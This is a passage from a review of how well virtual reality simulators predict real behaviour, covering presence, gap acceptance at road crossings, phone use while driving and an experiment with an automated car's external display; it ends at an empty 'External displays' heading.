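Mel Slater, a virtual reality researcher, proposed in 2009 that presence consists of two separate illusions. *A Separate Reality* (Slater and colleagues, 2022) restates and updates the idea. The place illusion is the feeling of being in the place shown. It arises when people can use their bodies to perceive the scene in the usual way, so that turning the head, bending down or looking behind an object changes the picture as it would in reality. The plausibility illusion is the feeling that the events are really happening. It depends on whether the scene responds to what people do, includes some events directed at them, and fits what they know about such situations.

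Slater and colleagues stress that people experiencing either illusion know for certain that the place and events are unreal, but tend to respond realistically anyway. If a heavy virtual cube falls toward someone's toes, the person will probably jump back. Therapists rely on such responses when they treat phobias by exposing patients to virtual versions of what they fear, because the treatment works only if the patients become anxious.

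Designers find it hard to predict what will make a virtual environment seem implausible. In one experiment, participants objected that soccer fans would never drink in a bar with that kind of decor. Doctors who met virtual patients complained that they couldn't read the computer screen on the virtual desk. Yet patients being treated for fear of heights accepted a whale swimming between tall buildings without comment. People seem harder to convince when they know a situation well, and nearly every adult is an expert at crossing streets. A virtual driver who never slows for someone on the road may therefore hurt plausibility more than crude graphics do.

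The theory explains a sudden jump better than it explains a considered choice. A person jumps away from the cube before thinking about it, but someone at the curb has several seconds to remember that the cars are harmless. This may be why participants in the plank experiment could hesitate at the drop and later step into it. Researchers also disagree about whether presence is the right concept. In *Congruence and Plausibility, Not Presence*, Latoschik and Wienrich (2022) argue that congruence and plausibility determine how people experience virtual scenes and what effects the scenes have.

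### Whether presence scores predict realistic action

If presence makes people act realistically, researchers could check a simulator with a questionnaire that measures presence. Gromer and colleagues tested part of this idea by showing half of their participants detailed scenery with sound and the other half simplified scenery without it. In the first forest scene, the detailed version raised the average presence rating from 44 to 60 out of 100. But it did not make people more afraid of the virtual canyon or change their heart rate or skin conductance.

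The canyon raised presence ratings in both versions. Fear can therefore make people feel more present, which helps to explain why fear and presence ratings correlated at 0.62 at the canyon. In the group with better scenery, people who had felt more present in the forest later reported more fear at the canyon, so some people may be more susceptible to virtual scenes than others. This finding came from an exploratory analysis and did not hold in the group with simpler scenery. The change in scenery was a weak way to alter presence, so a stronger change might still affect fear.

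Slater and colleagues point out that a questionnaire asking people whether they felt present can put the idea into their heads. In an earlier study, Slater asked people how "colorful" their previous day had been, a concept invented for the purpose, and found that the answers correlated with other answers in the questionnaire. Schneider and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave similar presence scores to a physical environment and its virtual replica. Scores that barely differ between the two are unlikely to show how closely people's behavior in one matches their behavior in the other.

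In *A Presence Questionnaire for Understanding the Driving Simulator Experience*, Burnett, Donkor and Sharples developed 41 statements with the help of 225 people who had just driven in a simulator. The statements cover, for example, whether drivers felt they had been on a journey and whether they felt compelled to obey the road signs. The researchers had not yet compared the answers with how people drove.

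### Repetition

People in virtual experiments often do the same task many times. In the plank experiment, participants walked farther as the trials went on, while their anxiety and excitement declined. Those whose anxiety fell fastest tended to increase their risk taking fastest. Their anxiety at the start made no detectable difference.

Some of this loss of fear may happen with real danger too, as when workers become careless about a familiar hazard. But Haj-Ali and colleagues acknowledge that knowing there is no danger may speed it up. Participants who stepped off the plank also learned that falling did not hurt them, whereas someone who survives a dangerous crossing on a real street learns only that no car hit them that time.

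Researchers usually average over many trials in virtual street-crossing experiments. Nazemi and colleagues found that participants learned a great deal as they went through the street scenarios. If participants accept shorter gaps each time, the average will depend on how many crossings the researcher scheduled. Reporting the first crossing separately would show how large the problem is, although a first crossing may also reflect unfamiliarity with the headset.

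### Points, time pressure and distraction

Schneider and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, tested what happens when a virtual crossing becomes a game. Their 36 participants, aged 25 on average, wore headsets and walked across a single lane 3.5 meters wide. Cars passed at 30 km/h, and the gaps between them grew longer over time, so participants had to wait for a bigger gap. They each made 32 crossings and were told to cross safely but as fast as possible.

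For half of the participants, a gold coin appeared on the far sidewalk. They earned 15 points for collecting it, lost 40 points for a collision, and lost one point every five seconds. The points had no cash value. These participants also saw their score and a timer, and heard game sounds.

| | Effect of the game | Effect of the distraction |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted gap | −0.57 s | −0.05 s |
| Average walking speed | +0.41 m/s | 0.00 m/s |
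| Time between leaving the car's path and its arrival | −0.23 s | −0.04 s |

At 30 km/h, a car travels nearly 5 meters in the time by which the accepted gap shrank. The players made up for more than half of that reduction by walking faster and timing their crossings better, so they had about a quarter of a second less to spare than the other group. The averages fell mainly because players rarely waited for the large gaps that some people in the other group preferred. The 95 percent interval for the effect on the accepted gap runs from −0.91 to −0.24 seconds, so the direction of the effect is fairly clear even with 36 people.

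The scoring made haste look more attractive than it was. Players lost one point for every five seconds they waited and 40 points if they were hit, so a player who thought only about points would accept up to a 2.5 percent chance of being hit to save five seconds. Someone who took that risk at every crossing on a real street would be hit about once in 40 crossings. Even so, a player could wait for three minutes and lose fewer points than in a single collision. Schneider and colleagues suggest that the steady loss of points was more noticeable than a rare collision. They changed the score, the timer, the sounds and the description of the task all at once, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. Other researchers have found that time pressure alone can make people take more risks. In one virtual experiment that Schneider and colleagues cite, the sound of a ticking clock made both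 children and adults cross less safely.

Each participant made half of the crossings while doing a distracting task, which was to listen to a series of numbers and repeat each one after hearing the next. The distraction lowered presence scores but had almost no effect on how people crossed. The game did not significantly change presence scores, but it did change how people crossed, and the crossings of people who were not playing it looked closer to those on real streets. Someone judging realism by presence scores would therefore have concluded that the distraction, rather than the game, made the simulation less realistic.

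### Observers and pay

Even without adding a game, experimenters can influence how much risk participants take. In the plank experiment, two experimenters were in the room while participants decided how far to walk. A participant might take fewer risks to seem sensible, or more to seem brave or helpful. Nazemi and colleagues review research showing that companions can also influence risk taking in both directions. In one study, people with an adventurous partner accepted smaller gaps in traffic than those with a cautious partner. In another, young teenagers took riskier gaps with a friend than alone. Real streets also have onlookers, so an empty virtual sidewalk may distort behavior both by leaving them out and by adding a researcher.

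Most participants get a flat fee, such as the £6 in the plank experiment, which pays them for finishing and not for staying safe. Fining them for collisions would restore some of *H*, but no study would set a fine large enough to match the harm of a broken leg. *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002) reports an experiment in which people chose between safer and riskier lotteries. They became much more cautious when real prizes were multiplied by 20 or more, but multiplying hypothetical prizes had little effect. Likewise, making a virtual car look more lethal may not make people more careful if they know that nothing is at stake.

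### The dispute over phone conversations

Researchers have long disagreed about how dangerous it is to talk on the phone while driving, and much of the disagreement is between simulator studies and recordings of everyday driving. Strayer, Drews and Crouch (2006), in *A Comparison of the Cell Phone Driver and the Drunk Driver*, had 40 adults follow a car that braked occasionally in a simulator. While talking on a phone, they were 9 percent slower to brake and took 19 percent longer to get back up to speed. Three hit the car in front while talking, and none did while undistracted or legally drunk. Hands-free phones were no better than handheld ones. Caird, Willness and colleagues (2008) pooled 33 studies, many of them in simulators, and estimated that phone conversations added about a quarter of a second to reaction times.

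Studies that used cameras in real vehicles had different results. Olson, Hanowski and colleagues (2009), in *Driver Distraction in Commercial Vehicle Operations*, found that truck drivers were less than half as likely to have a crash, near-crash or other dangerous event while talking on a hands-free phone. Talking on a handheld phone made no clear difference, while texting multiplied the odds by 23. Klauer, Guo and colleagues (2014) recorded novice and experienced car drivers and found that dialing increased the risk for both groups, but talking did not.

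One explanation is that drivers choose when to call. Suppose a conversation doubles the risk of a crash, but drivers talk only where the risk is half as high as usual, such as on a quiet highway. Recordings would then show the ordinary risk during calls, because 2 × 0.5 = 1. In a simulator, the experimenter decides when the conversation happens, often just as the car in front brakes. The simulator study and the recordings could both be accurate, since the study measures the effect of a conversation at a given moment and the recordings measure the risk during calls that drivers choose to make.

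Drivers on real roads can also cut a conversation short, slow down or leave more space. For a truck driver on a long night shift, talking may even help by keeping the driver awake. The studies also measure different things, with some measuring delayed reactions and others counting crashes. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 7 meters during a quarter-second delay, but the delay causes a crash only if the driver needed that distance to avoid one.

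Researchers who think that talking on the phone while driving is dangerous object to how these studies measure risk. Cameras record few serious crashes, so many of the studies rely on near-crashes and sudden maneuvers. A driver who fails to notice a hazard and gets lucky makes no sudden maneuver, so the event may never enter the data. The researchers also object to using ordinary driving as the comparison, because it includes eating, daydreaming and other distractions. When Dingus, Guo and colleagues (2016) compared 905 recorded crashes with driving by people who were alert, sober and attentive, they found that talking on a handheld phone roughly doubled the odds of a crash.

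Studies of phone records disagree about how much using a phone while driving raises the risk of a crash. Redelmeier and Tibshirani (1997) studied 699 drivers who had crashed, and compared their calls just before the crash with their calls during an earlier period. They estimated that using a phone quadrupled the risk. Young (2012) objected that many of these people would not have been driving for the whole of the earlier period, which makes calls before the crash look unusually common. Bhargava and Pathania (2013) found that drivers made more calls after 9 p.m., when American phone companies cut their prices, but did not crash more often.

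The lack of danger could contribute to the simulator results, since a driver who can't be hurt may pay more attention to the conversation. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2013) provide some evidence that this isn't the main explanation. They gave people the same distracting tasks in a laboratory, in a simulator and in an instrumented car on residential streets, and the pattern of distraction was broadly similar in all three. Drivers in real danger were still impaired when the researchers decided what they had to do. The freedom to choose when to talk seems more important, and a researcher could allow this in a simulator by letting drivers decide when to answer.

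### Moral choices

Moral dilemmas can also test whether people act in a virtual scene as they say they would. In a common example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it toward one. Navarrete and colleagues (2012) put people in a three-dimensional virtual version with a switch, and about 90 percent diverted the trolley, which is close to what people usually say they would do.

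What people say and what they do in virtual scenes differ more when the choice is more personal. In *Virtual Morality*, Francis and colleagues (2016) used a version in which the only way to save the group is to push someone off a bridge. Far more people pushed the virtual person than judged pushing acceptable when they read about it. Patil, Cogoni and colleagues (2014) also found that people were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several in virtual scenes than in written dilemmas, even though the virtual scenes were more arousing.

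Pushing a virtual person off a bridge harms nobody, so people who do it could be showing what they would really do, or could equally feel free to do something they would never do on a real bridge. Deciding between these explanations requires a choice that people believe has real consequences. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, told people that a machine was about to give a painful electric shock to five mice, and that pressing a button would send it to a single mouse instead. No mouse received a shock, but the participants did not know that. About 84 percent pressed the button, compared with 66 percent of those who only imagined the situation. Among those who faced the mice, answers to written dilemmas did not predict who pressed the button.

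As in the virtual studies, people were more willing to sacrifice one for several when they acted than when they answered in words. However, the experiment had no virtual version, and shocking a mouse is very different from killing a person. It gives a reason to distrust stated judgments, but it does not show that virtual choices are a better guide. An engineer who wants to know how people think an automated car should choose between victims would have to decide whether to believe what they say or what they do in a headset, with no real behavior to check either against.

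### Finding the way when there is little danger

If people behave differently in virtual environments mainly because they cannot be hurt, the difference should nearly vanish in tasks that are safe anyway. In *Comparison of pedestrian wayfinding behavior*, van Beek, Duives and colleagues (2024) compared 34 people finding rooms in a university building in Delft with 36 who had done the same tasks in a virtual copy, wearing a headset and moving with a handheld controller.

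| | Real building | Virtual building |
|---|---|---|
| Task on one floor: used a central connecting area | 65% | 67% |
| First task between floors: changed floors first | 97% | 75% |
| Second task between floors: changed floors first | 94% | 72% |
| Head turning during the one-floor task | 21.6° per second | 7.4° per second |

The real and virtual groups chose much the same routes on a single floor. When the room was on another floor, most people in both groups went to that floor before looking for the room, but this preference was significantly weaker among those wearing the headset. The virtual group also turned their heads at less than half the speed of the real group in every task. Total travel times were similar, at 489 seconds in the real building and 502 in the virtual one, but the virtual group took 14 seconds longer on the one-floor task and 10 seconds less on the last one.

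Walking along a corridor is safe in both places, so the absence of danger can't explain any of these differences. The controller is a more likely cause. It moved people in whatever direction they were facing, so anyone who glanced at a side door while walking would veer toward it. The virtual building also had larger signs, fewer objects to look at and one fewer staircase. At a virtual crossing, a controller that discourages people from turning their heads could make them look at traffic less, and a researcher might mistake this for indifference to risk.

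Simple equipment can work well when the choice is simple. *Comparing the route-choice behavior of pedestrians around obstacles* compared nearly 700 visitors filmed leaving an exhibition hall with 138 people who used a mouse to move a figure through the hall on a computer screen, viewed from above. The virtual version used no headset and presumably gave people very little sense of presence. In both settings, people preferred closer and less crowded routes, and these preferences predicted more than 74 percent of their choices.

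Fire evacuation should be a harder test, because people normally run from a fire to save their lives. Van Beek and colleagues cite two studies in which people's choice of exit did not differ significantly between a physical hotel and its virtual replica. But researchers cannot ethically expose participants to a real fire, so the people in the physical hotel were not in mortal danger either. The agreement suggests that a headset can reproduce how people choose an exit in an experiment, but it does not show how they would choose in a real fire. The virtual experiment at Delft ended with an evacuation alarm, but participants in the real building walked back to the start without one, so the study had no physical evacuation to compare with the virtual one.

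### Separating missing danger from the equipment

People in virtual buildings sometimes act as if nothing can hurt them. Van Beek and colleagues mention an experiment in which participants using a headset chose much the same routes as people in the real building, but were more inclined to do implausible things such as jumping off a balcony. Any comparison between a headset and a dangerous real place is hard to interpret because both the danger and the equipment differ.

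One way to separate them is to measure the behavioral gap, G, in a safe task and in a dangerous one with the same equipment:

effect of missing danger = G(dangerous task) − G(safe task)

If a controller makes people start 0.3 seconds late in both tasks, subtracting one task's time from the other's removes that delay. This works only if the equipment affects both tasks equally, which is doubtful when one requires people to look around much more.

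The plank experiment provides the virtual half of this calculation, because people walked the virtual plank both at ground level and high up. For the real half, people would have to walk a real plank on the ground and then one hundreds of feet in the air. No ethics committee would allow that without a safety harness, which would remove most of the danger the researchers wanted to study.

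## Crossing a road in virtual reality and on a real street

Researchers can study road crossing on a real street fairly safely, unlike walking a plank hundreds of feet up, because participants can show when they would cross without actually crossing. Several teams have done this and repeated the task in a virtual copy of the same place. Their results conflict even on whether virtual reality makes pedestrians bolder or more careful.

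### One task in three settings

In the most direct comparison, *Pedestrian Crossing Decisions in Virtual Environments*, Schneider, Maruhn and colleagues (2021) gave the same task to 30 people on a test track, 30 in a CAVE and 30 in a headset. All were healthy and aged 20 to 35, and each group had equal numbers of men and women.

The track was a parking lot near Munich with a single lane 4.8 meters wide. Two cars approached from the right at 30 or 50 km/h, between 1 and 5 seconds apart. If the gap seemed long enough to cross safely, participants stepped forward when they would have set off, breaking a light beam that recorded the time. Each combination of speed and gap came up twice, so everyone made 20 decisions. The simulators showed a copy of the parking lot with the same models of car. The headset's picture was stereoscopic, unlike the CAVE's, and the headset also gave people a virtual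 body.

People accepted 47.5 percent of the gaps on the track, 45.0 percent in the CAVE and 36.0 percent in the headset. The acceptance rates for each gap, averaged over the two speeds, were as follows.

| Gap between the cars | Test track | CAVE | Headset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 2 s | 7% | 14% | 2% |
| 3 s | 47% | 44% | 23% |
| 4 s | 85% | 73% | 63% |
| 5 s | 99% | 93% | 93% |

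Linear interpolation between these points gives a critical gap, which people are as likely to accept as to reject, of about 3.1 seconds on the track, 3.2 in the CAVE and 3.7 in the headset. People in the CAVE accepted more of the very short gaps than people on the track did, and fewer of the long ones. These differences cancel out in the critical gap, which is partly why the CAVE and track figures are close. They also suggest that people in the CAVE were worse at telling safe gaps from unsafe ones.

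Both simulator groups also started later than people on the track, who usually set off just before the first car had completely passed. In the headset, the delay was 0.35 to 0.46 seconds whatever the speed or the length of the gap, so a researcher could correct for it by subtracting a single number. In the CAVE, the delay grew with the gap, from about 0.3 seconds for short gaps at 30 km/h to 0.6 seconds for long ones at 50 km/h. The CAVE projected no image on the floor, so cars disappeared when directly in front of the participant, which may have made people wait until the first car came back into view.

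Schneider and colleagues used each person's walking speed to work out who would have been hit by the second car. They counted 11 such crossings on the track (3.8 percent of accepted gaps), 6 in the headset (2.8 percent) and 31 in the CAVE (11.5 percent). Both the headset and CAVE groups started late, but the headset group refused most of the gaps in which a late start would have led to a collision, while the CAVE group took more of the short gaps.

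The experiment has several limitations. Participants didn't actually cross, so they couldn't hurry to make up for a bad decision, as several said they normally would. Each setting also had different participants. The track was in Germany and both simulators were in Versailles, so any difference between Germans and French people would look like an effect of virtual reality. Schneider and colleagues cite research suggesting that Germans are, if anything, more patient, which would make the track group more reluctant to cross instead of less. The comparison between the CAVE and the headset avoids this problem because both were in the same building.

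The participants judged the differences poorly. Those on the track tended to think they would take more risks in ordinary traffic, while those in the simulators tended to think they would be more careful there. But the headset group had already accepted fewer gaps than the track group, which faced real cars.

### Whether speed matters only in simulators

Schneider and colleagues conclude that the cars' speed significantly affected whether people accepted a gap between cars in both simulators, but not on the track. If this is right, it matters more than the difference in overall caution, because it suggests that people in simulators judge gaps by distance instead of time.

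The estimates below show how an increase in car speed affected gap acceptance and starting times. Acceptance is measured in log-odds, where zero means no effect and a positive number means people accepted more gaps when the cars were faster.

| | Effect on acceptance (95% interval) | Delay in starting (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Test track | 2.04 (−0.35 to 4.61) | 0.24 s (0.01 to 0.47) |
| CAVE | 3.04 (0.57 to 5.74) | 0.31 s (0.08 to 0.54) |
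| Headset | 3.07 (0.28 to 6.10) | 0.32 s (0.07 to 0.56) |

The track's interval for acceptance includes zero and the other two don't, but the three intervals overlap almost completely. A significant result in one setting and a non-significant result in another don't establish that the settings differ, which requires testing the difference directly. The CAVE's estimate is 1.0 higher than the track's, with a standard error of about 1.8 for the difference if the two estimates are treated as independent. The data are therefore compatible with either no difference or a large one. Speed also delayed people's starts on the track, by nearly as much as in the simulators.

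Schneider and colleagues report that the effect of car speed on the safety margin, the time between the pedestrian leaving the car's path and the car's arrival, depended on the setting. The raw acceptance rates show a similar pattern, rising by about 1 percentage point on the track and 8 in the CAVE when car speed increased from 30 to 50 km/h.

It seems likely that speed affects crossing decisions differently in simulators. The Munich and Versailles experiment can't establish this by itself, but other research gives it some support. *Wait or cross?* (Ye, Che and colleagues, 2026), a review of two decades of work on gap acceptance, describes a CAVE experiment by Tian and colleagues (2022) in which 60 people accepted shorter gaps when cars were faster. But when Kadali and Vedagiri (2020) analyzed 46,170 accepted and rejected gaps on video from eight crossings in Mumbai, they found that higher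 speeds made people less likely to accept a gap. Pedestrians in Mumbai may differ from laboratory volunteers in many other ways, but an effect that reverses direction is more worrying than one that is merely larger in one place.

### Studies with other answers

Feldstein and Dyszak tested the same 30 people on a real road and in a headset, using what they call the step-back method. Each person faced an approaching car and stepped back when it no longer seemed safe to cross. According to Schneider and colleagues, the shortest time that people considered acceptable averaged about 2 seconds in the headset and 2.8 seconds on the road. By this measure, the headset made people bolder. The order of the settings made no difference, so practice is unlikely to be the reason.

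*The Reality of Virtual Reality* (Bhagavathula, Williams and colleagues, 2018) found no difference between the real and virtual settings on most tasks, including saying whether one would cross and rating the risk. People judged the cars' speed differently, however. Schneider and colleagues report that the virtual cars seemed faster, and that 26.5 percent intended to cross in the real setting and fewer in the virtual one. *Virtual Reality as a Tool to Evaluate Pedestrian Safety*, a related study from Virginia Tech, also found a difference in speed estimates but none in intentions. It concludes that virtual reality can be used to evaluate pedestrian safety at speeds of 25 mph (40 km/h) and below, but this depends on treating a non-significant difference as a match.

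Schwebel, Gaines and Severson (2008) tested whether individuals behaved consistently when making crossings in a virtual street and in the identical real one. Behavior in the two settings was correlated among both the 102 children and the 74 adults. This is some evidence of predictive validity, but Schneider and colleagues describe the correlations as moderate, and even a correlation of 0.5 would account for only a quarter of the variation between people. A correlation also doesn't show whether the group was bolder in one setting, because it would be the same if everyone waited for a gap in traffic two seconds longer in one setting than in the other.

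*Demonstration of virtual reality simulation as a tool* (Angulo and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary pedestrians at a crosswalk in Virginia with people in a virtual copy of it. Ye and colleagues report that the study had 153 pedestrians on video and 49 in virtual reality, with critical gaps of 5.12 seconds on the street and 7 seconds in the copy. A car at 40 km/h travels about 21 meters in the extra 1.88 seconds. A programmer who used the virtual figure to predict what real pedestrians do would expect many of them to wait when they are about to step out.

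Yet according to the study's summary, the two groups accepted similar gaps, with a median of 8.05 seconds on the street and 8.20 in virtual reality. Both findings can be true, because the gap a person accepts depends on which gaps occur in the traffic. If one person needs 5 seconds and another needs 7, and the next three gaps are 3, 4 and 9 seconds long, both will reject the first two and accept the third. The critical gap also takes the rejected gaps into account, so it is better at revealing differences in how long a gap people need. Average walking speeds were also close, at 5.3 km/h on the street and 5.7 in virtual reality.

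| Comparison | Measure | Real | Virtual | People in virtual reality were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues, headset | Gaps accepted | 47.5% | 36.0% | More careful |
| Schneider and colleagues, CAVE | Gaps accepted | 47.5% | 45.0% | Similar overall |
| Feldstein and Dyszak | Shortest acceptable time | 2.8 s | 2.0 s | Bolder |
| Bhagavathula and colleagues | Intended to cross | 26.5% | Lower | Not significantly different |
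| Angulo and colleagues | Critical gap | 5.12 s | 7 s | More careful |
| Angulo and colleagues | Median accepted gap | 8.05 s | 8.20 s | Similar |

### Why the direction changes

Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Schneider and colleagues suggest that people in virtual reality are slower to make any decision, whether to accept a gap or to reject one. This would make people look cautious in Schneider and colleagues' task, where someone who hesitates misses the gap or knows that they need a longer one, but bold in the step-back task, where the car keeps coming while they hesitate.

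Hesitation could explain roughly half or more of each difference, even though the two differences point in opposite directions. If people allowed for their own slowness, a hesitation of 0.4 seconds, about the delay in the headset, would raise the critical gap on the track from 3.1 to 3.5 seconds. The critical gap in the headset was 3.7 seconds. The same hesitation would lower Feldstein and Dyszak's threshold from 2.8 to 2.4 seconds, and the observed threshold was 2.0 seconds.

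Speed could also reverse the direction. Suppose that a person needs *T* seconds on a real street, but in a headset relies on distance and needs *D* meters. When cars travel at speed *v*, the behavioral gap is

G(*v*) = D / v − T

The pedestrian from earlier, who wanted 40 meters in the headset, might need 4 seconds on a real street. A car at 30 km/h covers 40 meters in 4.8 seconds, so this person is 0.8 seconds more careful in the headset. At 50 km/h the car takes 2.9 seconds, so the same person is 1.1 seconds bolder in the headset. The two settings agree at 36 km/h, and a researcher testing at that speed might conclude that the simulator is valid. Schneider and colleagues found that their headset group differed less from the track group at 50 km/h than at 30, but they point out that this doesn't mean people perceived the faster cars more accurately, since two errors can cancel out.

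The equipment and the participants also vary between studies. Schneider and colleagues cite an experiment by Mallaro and colleagues (2017) in which people accepted smaller gaps in a headset than in a CAVE, the reverse of what Schneider's group found. Mallaro's participants actually crossed, while Schneider's only stepped forward. Schneider and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 11- and 12-year-olds crossed more slowly and had more collisions in a headset than in a CAVE. The real-world setting differs between studies too. Volunteers on a closed parking lot know that a researcher is watching and that the drivers expect them, while the pedestrians filmed in Virginia were on their way somewhere.

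The experiments differ too much for their results to be averaged into a general correction, because large errors in opposite directions could cancel out and leave a pooled estimate near zero.

### The crosswalk at Alcalá

The comparisons so far used cars that kept a constant speed. *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios* describes an experiment at the University of Alcalá with an automated car that stopped for pedestrians. The experiment compared two ways for the car to signal that it would stop. The 18 participants were 24 to 62 years old, and half had never worn a headset.

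The researchers built a full-size digital copy of a campus crosswalk in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. In both places, the participant waited with their back to the road and turned around when the car was about 40 meters away. Parked vehicles and plants blocked the view, so the participant had to take two or three steps before seeing the car properly. They then walked across, in virtual reality as well as on the street.

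The car approached at 30 km/h and braked either gently, at 0.9 m/s², or hard, at 1.8 m/s². From the formula *v*²/2*a*, gentle braking takes about 39 meters and hard braking about 19. The external display was either off or on. When on, it showed red at first and turned green once the car had covered 30 percent of its braking distance, with about 27 meters left in the gentle version and 13 in the hard one. After a warm-up in which the car didn't stop, everyone experienced all four combinations in random order.

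People looked at the car for longer in virtual reality than on the street in all four versions. Most of the extra looking came after they had decided to cross and were already walking. With the car's display off, people in virtual reality also let the car come significantly closer before deciding to cross and reported feeling less safe, though the difference in reported safety did not reach the usual threshold for significance when the car braked hard. With the display on, neither difference was significant. People also tended to take slower steps in virtual reality. When the car braked gently with its display on, they took an average of 2.5 strides in the four seconds around the decision, compared with 3.3 on the street.

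### When the ranking changes

The most important claim from Alcalá is that people on the street gave priority to the car's movement, while in virtual reality the display influenced them more. The test case is a choice between two cars. One brakes gently with its display off, so only its movement shows that it will stop. The other brakes hard with its display on.

A changed ranking like this is worse than a constant offset. The invented figures below show why. They give the car's distance when people decide to cross. The designer wants people to decide early, while the car is still far away.

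| | Street | Virtual, constant offset | Virtual, changed ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle braking, no display | 20 m | 16 m | 14 m |
| Hard braking, display | 15 m | 11 m | 17 m |

Every distance in the second column is 4 meters too short, but the designer will still choose gentle braking and can recover the real distances by adding 4 meters to each. With the third column, the designer will choose the wrong car. Adding a constant doesn't help, because it changes both numbers by the same amount. To find the right correction, the designer would have to test both cars on a street, which would make the virtual experiment unnecessary.

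Virtual reality ranks two designs in the wrong order when the gap between virtual and real behavior changes from one design to the other by more than the real difference between them, and in the opposite direction. This is therefore most likely to happen with designs that are nearly equal on the street, which are also the ones a company is most likely to want to test. A reversed ranking does not meet even Blaauw's loose definition of relative validity.

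The evidence that this happened at Alcalá is less clear than the paper's conclusion suggests, because it consists of a distance for the street and an answer to a question about feeling safe for virtual reality. Comparing the same measure in both settings gives a milder result.

| | Street | Virtual reality |
|---|---|---|
| Distance when deciding to cross | Greater for gentle braking without the display | No significant difference |
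| Feeling of safety | No significant difference | Greater for hard braking with the display |

Both measures shifted toward the display in virtual reality, so the change is probably real. But neither showed significant preferences in opposite directions on the street and in virtual reality.

The distance measure is also biased toward gentle braking. A participant could see a gently braking car begin to slow almost 40 meters away, but the display on the hard-braking car turned green only in the last 13 meters or so. Anyone who waited for green would decide with the car close by, however much they trusted the display. To compare the two signals fairly, the researchers would have to show both at the same distance.

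The equipment may also explain why people relied more on the display in virtual reality than on the real street. The paper says that the virtual display was more conspicuous than the real one, which people saw in bright sunshine, and suggests adjusting its brightness. Some participants did not hear the virtual engine, so they had less information about the braking. If a simulator makes one signal stronger and another weaker, people will rely more on the stronger one. Better equipment could correct this, whereas a general tendency to trust displays in virtual reality would be much harder to remove.

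### How firm the Alcalá results are

The experiment had only 18 participants, and the simulator displayed only 15 to 20 frames a second. At that rate, a car moving at 30 km/h jumps forward 40 to 55 centimeters between frames, compared with 9 centimeters in a headset that displays 90 frames a second. Jerky movement makes braking harder to see, and might by itself explain why people watched the car for longer.

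The paper reports its comparisons as percentages of "certainty", such as 95.9 percent that people hesitated longer in virtual reality when the car braked gently without the display. This figure comes from a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in one direction only. It means that if there were no real difference, chance would produce one at least this large in that direction 4.1 percent of the time, not that longer hesitation is 95.9 percent likely to be real. The researchers had no firm reason to rule out a difference in the opposite direction, and testing for both directions doubles the 4.1 percent to 8.2 percent, above the usual limit of 5 percent. The results for extra looking while crossing and for the difference in distance without the display are much stronger, with certainties of more than 99 percent.

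To reach an overall verdict on caution, the paper combines four measures with Fisher's method. This takes the probability *p* from each test and adds up the logarithms:

X = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ln p₃ + ln p₄)

A large X means that the combined test results would be surprising if there were no difference between virtual reality and the street. Without the display, the resulting certainty that people were more cautious in virtual reality was 99.9 percent when the car braked gently and 99.7 percent when it braked hard. With the display on, it was 72.5 percent for gentle braking and 26.4 percent for hard braking. For hard braking with the display on, the certainty that people were more cautious on the street was 52.7 percent. If the last two figures were the probabilities of opposite conclusions, they should add up to about 100 percent, but they add up to 79.

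Fisher's method requires the tests to be independent, and these are not. Two of the measures are how long a person hesitates and how far away the car is when they decide. The car follows a fixed course, so a longer hesitation means a closer car, and combining the two measures counts much the same fact twice. Feeling unsafe and finding the braking aggressive are probably related as well. Leaving out hesitation and combining the other three results still gives a certainty above 99 percent for both types of braking without the display.

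A deeper problem is what "cautious" means. The paper counts a shorter distance to the car as more caution, on the grounds that the person waited to be sure it was stopping. In Feldstein and Dyszak's experiment, letting the car come closer counted as less caution. The difference is that their car didn't yield and the one at Alcalá always did. A car that brakes at a constant rate *a* and has *L* meters left before it stops is moving at √(2*aL*). If it suddenly stopped braking, it would cover those meters in

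L / √(2aL) = √(L / 2a)

With gentle braking, this is 3.3 seconds at 20 meters and 2.4 seconds at 10. Someone who waits until the car is 10 meters away has better evidence that it will stop, but less time to get out of the way if its brakes or software fail. Whether waiting is careful therefore depends on which danger is being considered.

The results also don't show that the behavioral gap vanishes when the display is on. With 18 people, a moderate difference can easily fail to reach significance. For distance, the certainty with the display on was still 88 percent for gentle braking and 78 percent for hard braking, and the difference was in the same direction as without the display. The paper doesn't directly test whether the display made the gap smaller, and the claim about speed has the same weakness.

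The real-street test was safer than crossing an ordinary street. A backup driver sat at the wheel, a supervisor in the back could make an emergency stop, and the car yielded in all four measured crossings. The experiment therefore compares a virtual car with a carefully supervised real one, and does not show how people would treat an automated car they met by chance.

### Walking and looking

Even when a simulator reproduces people's decisions about crossing, it can distort how they move. In *Differences in street crossing behavior between virtual and real environments*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) used motion capture to record 179 people of various ages crossing at a normal walk, a fast walk and a run. They compared a real setting, virtual reality with plenty of space, and virtual reality with little space. Limb angles were similar in all three settings, but speed, stride length and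 path differed. In the large virtual space, people went straight for about the first 2.8 meters and then drifted, and those who were older or moving faster drifted more. In the small space, their movements were badly distorted.

Zou and colleagues recommend limiting virtual crossings to a normal pace and about 2.8 meters. That is less than the width of a typical lane, so a researcher following this advice could record someone stepping into the road but not reaching the other side. Angulo and colleagues found no significant difference in walking speed, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the recommendation, because average speed can be accurate even when the path is not.

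In *Evaluation of an assistance system supporting older pedestrians' road crossing*, Wiczorek and Protzak (2022) tested a walking frame that detects the curb and vibrates cuffs on the user's arms as a reminder to stop and look. They tried it with 23 people over 65 in virtual reality and with 26 on a quiet real street. In virtual reality, the average number of head movements per crossing rose from 6.5 to 7.9 with the device. People also turned their heads more with it on the street, but that result was only marginally significant.

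The other intended effect is harder to confirm. In virtual reality, people stopped at the curb slightly more often with the device, 2.2 times in 18 crossings compared with 1.6 without it. On the street, the device made no difference to how long people took to approach the curb. Stopping and approach time are different measures, so the results may not conflict. About 70 percent of the virtual group agreed that the device increases safety, but most people who used it on the street said it had given them no advantage.

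### External displays

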